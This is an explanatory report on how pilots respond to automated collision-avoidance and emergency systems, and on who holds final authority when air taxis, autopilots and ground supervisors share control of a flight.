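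In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) had airline pilots fly in a simulator while a controller guided them through a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgment. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the duration of a TCAS command, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Even a brief lapse meant that a run was not fully compliant, so a pilot who strayed for one second of a 30-second command would have complied for about 97% of the time but not fully.

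A training programme increased pilots' compliance with automated alerts, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes training of this kind, in which pilots practised with conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control, and their compliance in such conflicts rose.

Pritchett and Fleming found that automating the manoeuvre made full compliance more common. But it greatly reduced the percentage of compliance in crossing climbs, where the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

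*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes a study in which pilots let the autopilot fly the command from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected the autopilot when the command was confusing or contradicted the controller's instructions. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) adds that they disconnected it in some of the situations in which pilots flying by hand had historically not complied. A crossing climb is alarming because it first takes the aircraft toward the other aircraft's altitude. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot halfway through the manoeuvre may follow neither the TCAS command nor the controller's instructions.

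Automation seems to help most when the pilot agrees with a command but would carry it out slowly or imprecisely. If the pilot thinks the command is wrong, automation doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the pilot has to take back control before acting differently.

The automatic manoeuvre also caused problems after the danger had passed. Pilots had difficulty remembering which autopilot modes they had been using, and the system had in effect erased speed and altitude targets that the controller had assigned. An air taxi that automatically turned away from traffic could leave its pilot with the same problem a minute before landing, with no copilot to ask.

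### What Airbus pilots do in service

If the autopilot is on when the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issues a command, some Airbus aircraft fly the required vertical speed automatically while the pilots monitor. The pilots can take over at any time and fly by hand, using guidance on the display. Airbus Safety First's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, written before May 2022, reports that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases, based on Airbus's own analysis of more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights.

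Airbus does not give the number of commands used to calculate the percentage. If those flights averaged eight hours and received commands at the European rate, there would have been about 160. The true number may be lower because long-haul aircraft spend much of their time in emptier airspace.

The 91% is a generous measure of agreement. Because the autopilot acts unless the crew intervenes, the figure includes any crews who were too surprised to object as well as those who judged the manoeuvre to be right. It also doesn't measure how accurately the autopilot flew, although one that starts promptly and aims for the correct vertical speed should avoid most weak responses.

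When Airbus wrote the article, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function activated, although many of the others already had the necessary equipment. A pilot's access to an automated response therefore depends partly on whether the airline has paid to activate it.

### Helicopter pilots in an air taxi simulator

*Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023) describes the study closest to air taxi flight. At NASA's Ames Research Center, 12 helicopter pilots each flew an eVTOL simulator alone over the San Francisco Bay area at 120 knots. The collision avoidance system, ACAS XR, is a successor to TCAS for rotorcraft and, unlike TCAS, can command turns.

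ACAS XR gives two kinds of alert. About 90 seconds before the closest approach, it shows which directions and vertical speeds to avoid and leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot. About 30 seconds before it, the system commands a particular manoeuvre. Each pilot flew ten encounters in which they carried out the commands by hand, ten in which the aircraft carried them out automatically, and ten in which the pilot could act on the earlier alert.

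Pilots flying by hand began to respond after two seconds on average, well within the five seconds assumed in the system's design. They complied with more than 90% of commands. When the aircraft flew the manoeuvre automatically, pilots disengaged the automation in eight of 120 encounters. No aircraft came dangerously close to another.

These results are far better than the radar study's, but the simulator made compliance easy. Pilots received one command after another, so they were ready for the next. They had no wind, radio traffic or additional aircraft to consider. Most importantly, the simulator did not show the other aircraft outside the window, which removed the most common reason pilots in the survey gave for not obeying. Smith and colleagues regard the response times as the fastest anyone could reasonably expect with those controls.

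Pilots' attitudes again differed from their behaviour. They rated the commands as useful, at 4.46 out of 5, and thought the automatic manoeuvres were effective. But only seven of the 12 preferred the automatic version, about what chance would produce, and compliance was about the same whether the manoeuvres were flown by hand or automatically. This experiment therefore gives little reason to automate for the sake of compliance, though tired pilots on a real flight would be slower.

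The results on earlier advice may be more useful to a designer. When pilots could act on this advice, 97 of 120 encounters never reached the command stage. The pilots also made smaller turns and climbs because they started sooner. An assistant that gives a lone pilot time to choose might therefore avoid the need for many commands.

### When refusing is the right answer

The helicopter pilots contradicted 20 commands. In ten of these cases, the system commanded a descent and the pilot judged that the aircraft was getting too close to the ground. That version of ACAS XR had no information about terrain or obstacles.

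A study that counted only compliance would record these ten refusals as failures. But if the pilots judged their height correctly, they were right to refuse, because complying would have kept them flying toward the ground. The remaining refusals are harder to defend. In two, pilots turned back to their route before the command had ended. Turning back too early caused all four of the experiment's most serious losses of separation.

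Higher acceptance can make flying safer or more dangerous, depending on which advice pilots start to accept. Suppose a hypothetical assistant gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If its designers add explanations, pilots may become more willing to accept right and wrong recommendations alike.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 855 |
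| Right advice rejected | 180 | 45 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Overall acceptance | 74% | 91.5% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 89.5% |

With explanations, pilots accept more advice and make a larger share of correct decisions, but they also accept three times as much wrong advice. They reject good advice 135 fewer times and accept bad advice 40 more times. The explanations have therefore made flying less safe if accepting bad advice does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting good advice (135 ÷ 40).

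For the position sensor, both mistakes leave the aircraft using a wrong position, so the harm is similar and the change would probably be worthwhile. The harms differ more when choosing a landing pad, because a pilot who rejects a good pad may lose some seconds and fly to another, while one who accepts a blocked pad could arrive without enough energy to leave. Designers should therefore want pilots to accept the assistant's advice more readily about sensors than about pads, and a single score for "acceptance of the assistant" would hide this difference.

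### An assistant that no sample of pilots has tried

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test their sensor and landing assistant on a sample of pilots, and the later work on learning used a script in place of a pilot, so all four measures are unknown for this assistant.

The collision studies are a poor substitute for studies of the sensor warning. Pilots respond to a collision command with a trained reflex and mainly have to fly it accurately. With the sensor warning, they have to judge which of three positions to believe. Two seconds may be enough to start a climb, but probably not to look at a map, look outside and compare the two.

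A useful trial would include both real GPS faults and false warnings, in which lidar and the inertial unit are both wrong. The pilot should be able to see landmarks in some runs and only cloud in others, and some warnings should arrive during a radio call on a busy approach. Researchers would record "agree", "disagree" and silence separately. With the five-second switch, silence changes the sensor just as agreement does, so researchers who counted only sensor changes would mistake inattention for trust. They should also ask the pilot afterwards which sensor the aircraft was using, to check whether the pilot noticed the change.

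Such a trial would need many more runs than the NASA study had pilots. If 12 pilots each received one warning and all answered in time, the true rate of missed warnings could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that pilots miss fewer than 1%, researchers would need about 300 independent warnings without a miss. Giving each of 12 pilots the warning 25 times would reach that number, but the pilots would be expecting it by the third or fourth time.

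## Who should have the final say

American law already gives the final say to a person. eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" operating the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules in the same part of the code, as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

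In Europe, the general rule in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) gives the pilot in command final authority over "the disposition of the aircraft", which roughly means where it goes and what it does.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1111* (2024) has set specific rules for air taxis in the European Union since May 2025. The rules cover daytime flights in sight of the surface with a single pilot on board. That pilot is responsible for starting, continuing, diverting or ending the flight in the interest of safety, and may give any command needed to keep the aircraft and the people in it safe. In an emergency, the pilot must take whatever action they consider necessary, even if it breaks rules or procedures. Only a qualified pilot at the controls may power up the rotors for a flight, so the rules do not cover air taxis without a pilot on board.

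This settles which person has the final say, but not whether the aircraft must carry out that person's commands. The separate rules on cockpit equipment require only that the crew can intervene in a way that suits the task, which gives designers considerable freedom.

### What a pilot can hand over

Amy Pritchett's point that a pilot can delegate authority to software, but not responsibility, is based on Rule 91.3. Under this rule, the pilot in command is responsible no matter how much of the flying the software does, even if that pilot is remote (Aerospace America, 2026).

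Suppose an air taxi pilot lets the assistant pick a new landing pad after a go-around, and it picks one beside a construction crane that is missing from its map. The pilot can cancel the choice until touchdown. If the aircraft hits the crane, the pilot is still accountable for the collision, even though the display did not show the crane.

Rule 91.3 doesn't specify how much the software should do. Some people want the pilot to make every decision. Others would let software act by itself in defined emergencies or when the pilot doesn't answer. Companies such as Wisk want software to fly the whole trip while a person on the ground supervises.

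### The pilot always decides

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built this view into their assistant, and the pilots' unions defend it as a principle. The European Cockpit Association's August 2025 paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. The association argues that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations, and that somebody has to be able to step in when they do.

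The union also argues that pilots need authority to resist commercial pressure. This argument would hold even if the software never malfunctioned. An air taxi company could set its assistant to prefer its own landing pads, or to accept slightly worse weather on a busy Friday, and a pilot with the final say could refuse. The paper offers little evidence beyond the 737 MAX accidents, though, and the union represents people whose jobs are at stake. The paper also describes airline pilots, who work with other crew members, unlike air taxi pilots.

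Neogi and colleagues make a stronger case for keeping people involved. No design process will find every hazard in a complex system, so some surprises are certain. At present, people do most of the work of preventing these surprises and recovering from them. Researchers have studied how people fail far more than how they succeed, so designers have little data for building the same ability into software. Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOLs to rely on people for this for the foreseeable future. They want the pilot to have enough awareness, time and skill to intervene, but they do not call for the pilot to decide everything.

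According to Pritchett, something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually handle it quietly. In just over half of accidents, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it. Accident statistics leave out the malfunctions that pilots do resolve. In a million flights, about 200,000 would have a malfunction. If only one in 10,000 of those would have become an accident without a pilot, pilots would have prevented 20 accidents. Nobody knows the real fraction, so this is a reason to measure the accidents pilots prevent, not proof that pilots are safer.

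*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL*, the Aerofugia study, tried to quantify the pilot's contribution. Its simulation of random encounters with uncontrolled drones produced a collision in about 0.18% of cases. In many more, the drone came within 100 to 200 metres, close enough that a person or an automated system had to keep monitoring it and deciding what to do. The researchers then calculated how combinations of failures could lead to a catastrophe, and concluded that having a pilot can make one less likely. The calculation depends on how reliable they assumed the pilot to be. Aerofugia also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because, according to the study, an aircraft with a pilot should be simpler and easier to certify.

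A strict version of this view has a problem in an air taxi. If the only pilot faints, nobody is left to decide, and an assistant that always needs consent cannot act to prevent a crash.

### Software that acts in a defined emergency

Fighter pilots sometimes faint too, because hard turns drain blood from the brain. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects many American F-16s, can save them. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the jet's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

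The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Popular Science describes two of the rescues, in which F-16 pilots lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Together, these figures suggest that the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it this spring (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

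Auto GCAS takes little authority from the pilot. It activates so late that a conscious pilot who meant to avoid the ground would normally have pulled up already. It also decides only whether to pull up, and almost no pilot about to hit the ground would want to stay on course.

An air taxi has a harder version of the problem because it flies close to obstacles on purpose. Slowing by 2.5 knots per second, the rate in NASA's approach study, it would need about 370 metres to stop from 60 knots. An automatic system that braked that far from every wall would often interrupt a pilot who was about to turn. It could wait longer and then climb or turn, but passengers could not tolerate a pull-up nearly as hard as a fighter's. The designer would have to find a point where a careful pilot would certainly have acted already but the software still has room to avoid the obstacle.

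### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin, an avionics company, designed its Emergency Autoland for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with one button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that more than 1,700 aircraft carried it by December 2025.

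Autoland made its first complete landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. According to the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically because the cabin pressure fell too low. Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio as it flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, where it landed safely.

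Neither pilot was incapacitated. ABC News, which had first reported otherwise based on those radio messages, corrected its story. The pilots had decided to leave the system on. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* quotes the operator's reasons: they were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and the system was all or nothing. The operator also said the pilots were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned.

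The crew could therefore apparently have taken over. This account comes from the operator. When The Air Current examined the flight, the pilots had not spoken publicly and the FAA was investigating.

Leaving Autoland on was less obviously cautious than it sounds. The aircraft's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that the company certified it to a lower reliability standard than airliners' automatic landing systems because a flight with no working pilot would probably end badly without it.

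That reasoning may not carry over to a healthy crew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Autoland fails in one emergency in 1,000. Passengers whose pilot is unconscious are far safer with it, because they would otherwise face near-certain death. But for a crew with a one in 10,000 chance of crashing when flying by hand, Autoland is ten times as dangerous. If ice, cloud and mountains raise the crew's own risk to one in 100, Autoland is ten times safer. Only someone who knows the state of both the crew and the weather can make that comparison, and on this flight only the pilots did.

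The pilots had less information about the system itself. The Air Current found that the manual supplement does not explain that Autoland cannot perform a go-around. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the crew would have had to notice it and take over in time. They also had trouble communicating. One pilot radioed that they could use only the emergency frequency, and another voice replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Garmin had designed the system for frightened passengers and spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want.

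Buffalo River Aviation justified the decision by citing rule 91.3, which lets pilots break rules in an emergency. The pilots used that authority to leave the software in charge. Although the software could start by itself, the pilots kept the final say because they could still cancel it.

Autoland also acts on a pilot's silence. According to Thurber, it engages if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain period. A long silence is decent evidence that a pilot is unconscious, but the five seconds that the air taxi assistant waits may only mean that the pilot is talking to a controller. Acting after such a short silence is easier to justify for a sensor change that the pilot can reverse than for a landing.

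### Software flies and a person supervises

In every arrangement so far, a pilot and a computer share the controls, and some accidents result from this sharing. In 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed and killed 87 people, probably because the crew entered a number meant for one autopilot mode while the autopilot was in another. The consultant Anna Dietrich told The Air Current that fully automating every task in a function is generally safer, because it reduces or removes such errors. In engines, for example, computers now control fuel flow and power more consistently than a pilot could, without the pilot approving each adjustment.

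NASA's *About Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that remotely piloted aircraft could make air travel and cargo deliveries more affordable. The savings on pilots would grow if one person could look after several aircraft.

In 2026, Boeing-owned Wisk and NASA ran a four-day test in which one supervisor at a time oversaw three simulated aircraft. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes how supervisors in Wisk's laboratory spoke directly to air traffic controllers in a NASA simulator, both in routine flights and when things went wrong. Conventional traffic shared the airspace. The researchers measured the supervisors' response times, task delays, understanding of the situation and perceived workload.

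Wisk concluded that one person can safely manage three aircraft, Aerospace America reported. AIN (2026) quotes a Wisk manager who called the test the company's first of that ratio with NASA in a "high-fidelity, high-workload environment". Ryan's account lists the measures but gives no results, so an outsider cannot tell whether the supervisors were comfortable or close to their limit. Wisk had the aircraft follow predetermined instrument routes between two Bay Area airports, which is a sensible place to start but much simpler than a city with dozens of landing pads.

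Tests at NASA's Langley Research Center point to a similar limit. A consultant who attended the presentation told Aerospace America that the researchers considered more than four aircraft per supervisor "problematic". One of the researchers cautioned that the result might not apply everywhere.

The number of aircraft per supervisor matters because emergencies can overlap. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. With three aircraft, at least two will need it at once about 0.7% of the time, or 26 seconds per hour. With ten, the figure is 8.6%, or more than five minutes per hour. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a thunderstorm or a closed landing pad can affect every aircraft in the area at once. A second supervisor could take over one of the flights, but would need time to find out what was happening on it.

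Real flights without a pilot at the controls provide encouraging but limited evidence. The safety pilot on Joby's autonomous Caravan did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing, but was there to intervene. The Caravan is also a conventional airplane that uses runways. EHang reports more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei. Even if none had a serious accident, the true rate of serious accidents could be as high as about one in 1,700 flights, at 95% confidence.

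Neogi and colleagues expect regulators to approve supervision of several aircraft in steps, beginning with low-risk operations. American regulators already allow it for some small drones, case by case. Neogi and colleagues also suggest trying new divisions of work between people and machines first in jobs such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the public gains enough to justify some unknown risk.

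### Whether there is time to respond

A pilot who makes every decision needs time for each one. The rain shower left enough time, but a loss of power at low height does not. A design in which the assistant always waits for the pilot's consent is therefore safe only if no decision is ever too urgent to wait.

Software with authority to act in emergencies can cover those cases if the designer has defined them in advance. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot more opportunity to act first than most such systems do, because it waits until almost the last moment to act.

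A ground supervisor usually has less usable time than a pilot on board. An alert from one aircraft may arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another, and the supervisor then has to recall where the first one was going. People with too little to do may also respond slowly. The Aerofugia study cites simulations in which pilots' response times varied considerably with workload, so it calls for aircraft that stay stable when the human responds late. An air taxi that relies on ground supervision should be able to handle anything urgent without help and leave the supervisor decisions that can wait, such as which pad to use after a closure.

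### Whether the person knows better

The King Air's pilots knew they were conscious while the software was announcing over the radio that they were not. People on board can also see landmarks, smell smoke, feel vibration and notice that a passenger is ill, and the assistant may not detect any of these.

A pilot loses much of this advantage after a long flight with nothing to do. Neogi and colleagues warn that designers can easily give the machine every task it is good at and leave the pilot without the awareness needed to step in. That pilot formally has the final say but may have less information than the software when a decision is needed. Automatic rescue is easy to defend when the pilot is unconscious because the pilot then has no awareness of the situation at all.

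Supervisors on the ground know only what the aircraft sends them and what they can learn from other sources. They might know more about the weather and other traffic than a pilot flying among tall buildings, but they would be less able to judge a strange noise. If the assistant has misread its sensors, the supervisor's screen will probably show the same mistake. Neogi and colleagues worry about surprises that nobody thought to install a sensor for.

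### Whether the person can do anything

Final authority is worth little to someone who cannot change the outcome, and what a person can change depends on what has failed. A plausible design might leave these options:

| What has gone wrong | Pilot on board | Supervisor on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The landing pad is blocked | Chooses another pad | Chooses another pad, if the radio link works |
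| A position sensor is wrong | Looks outside and changes sensor | Compares the readings and changes sensor |
| The autopilot follows a bad route | Takes over with the stick | Sends a new route |
| The rotor-control computer fails completely | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing |

The last row is the rotor-control failure that Neogi and colleagues describe. Engineers call rotor control the inner loop, while the outer loop sets where the aircraft should go. The pilot's stick acts on the rotors only through the inner loop, so it may have no effect after a catastrophic fault there.

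In that failure, it makes no difference who has the final say. The pilot can do nothing, and neither can an emergency assistant that works through the same computer or a supervisor with a perfect radio link. Protection has to come from the design, for example by using several independent computers so that one can fail safely.

A whole-aircraft parachute would bypass the computer. Cirrus, which has sold light airplanes with one for decades, credits it with saving 270 lives. But a parachute needs height to open, and air taxis spend much of their time low over buildings.

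### Who answers for the result

According to The Air Current, if the King Air had crashed while Autoland was flying, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for leaving it on, whether or not they had the information to supervise it properly. The law would have been clear, but it would have been harsh to blame pilots whose manual did not tell them that the system could not go around.

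Dietrich separates responsibility for doing a task from accountability, which means having to answer for it. Software can do the task, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable. An organisation could therefore answer for an automatic action that no pilot had a real chance to stop. Standards bodies such as ASTM are studying how accountability might change as automation increases, but under the existing rules the pilot in command is still accountable.

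Companies that plan to remove the pilot from the aircraft may still want a pilot in command. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot that can handle a Cessna Caravan from taxi to landing, expects the pilot in command to become remote. A highly trained professional on the ground would be responsible and accountable for the flight, because aviation already works that way. This is straightforward with one aircraft, but a person supervising three would be accountable for all three flights, including those they were not watching when something went wrong.

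Suarez also asked what a person must know and be able to do before anyone can hold them accountable. To be accountable for the landing-pad decision, an air taxi pilot would need to know which pads were free, how much energy was left and why the assistant preferred one of them, and be able to choose another. No display could make it fair to hold the pilot responsible for a fault in the rotor-control computer, and it makes more sense for the manufacturer to answer for it.
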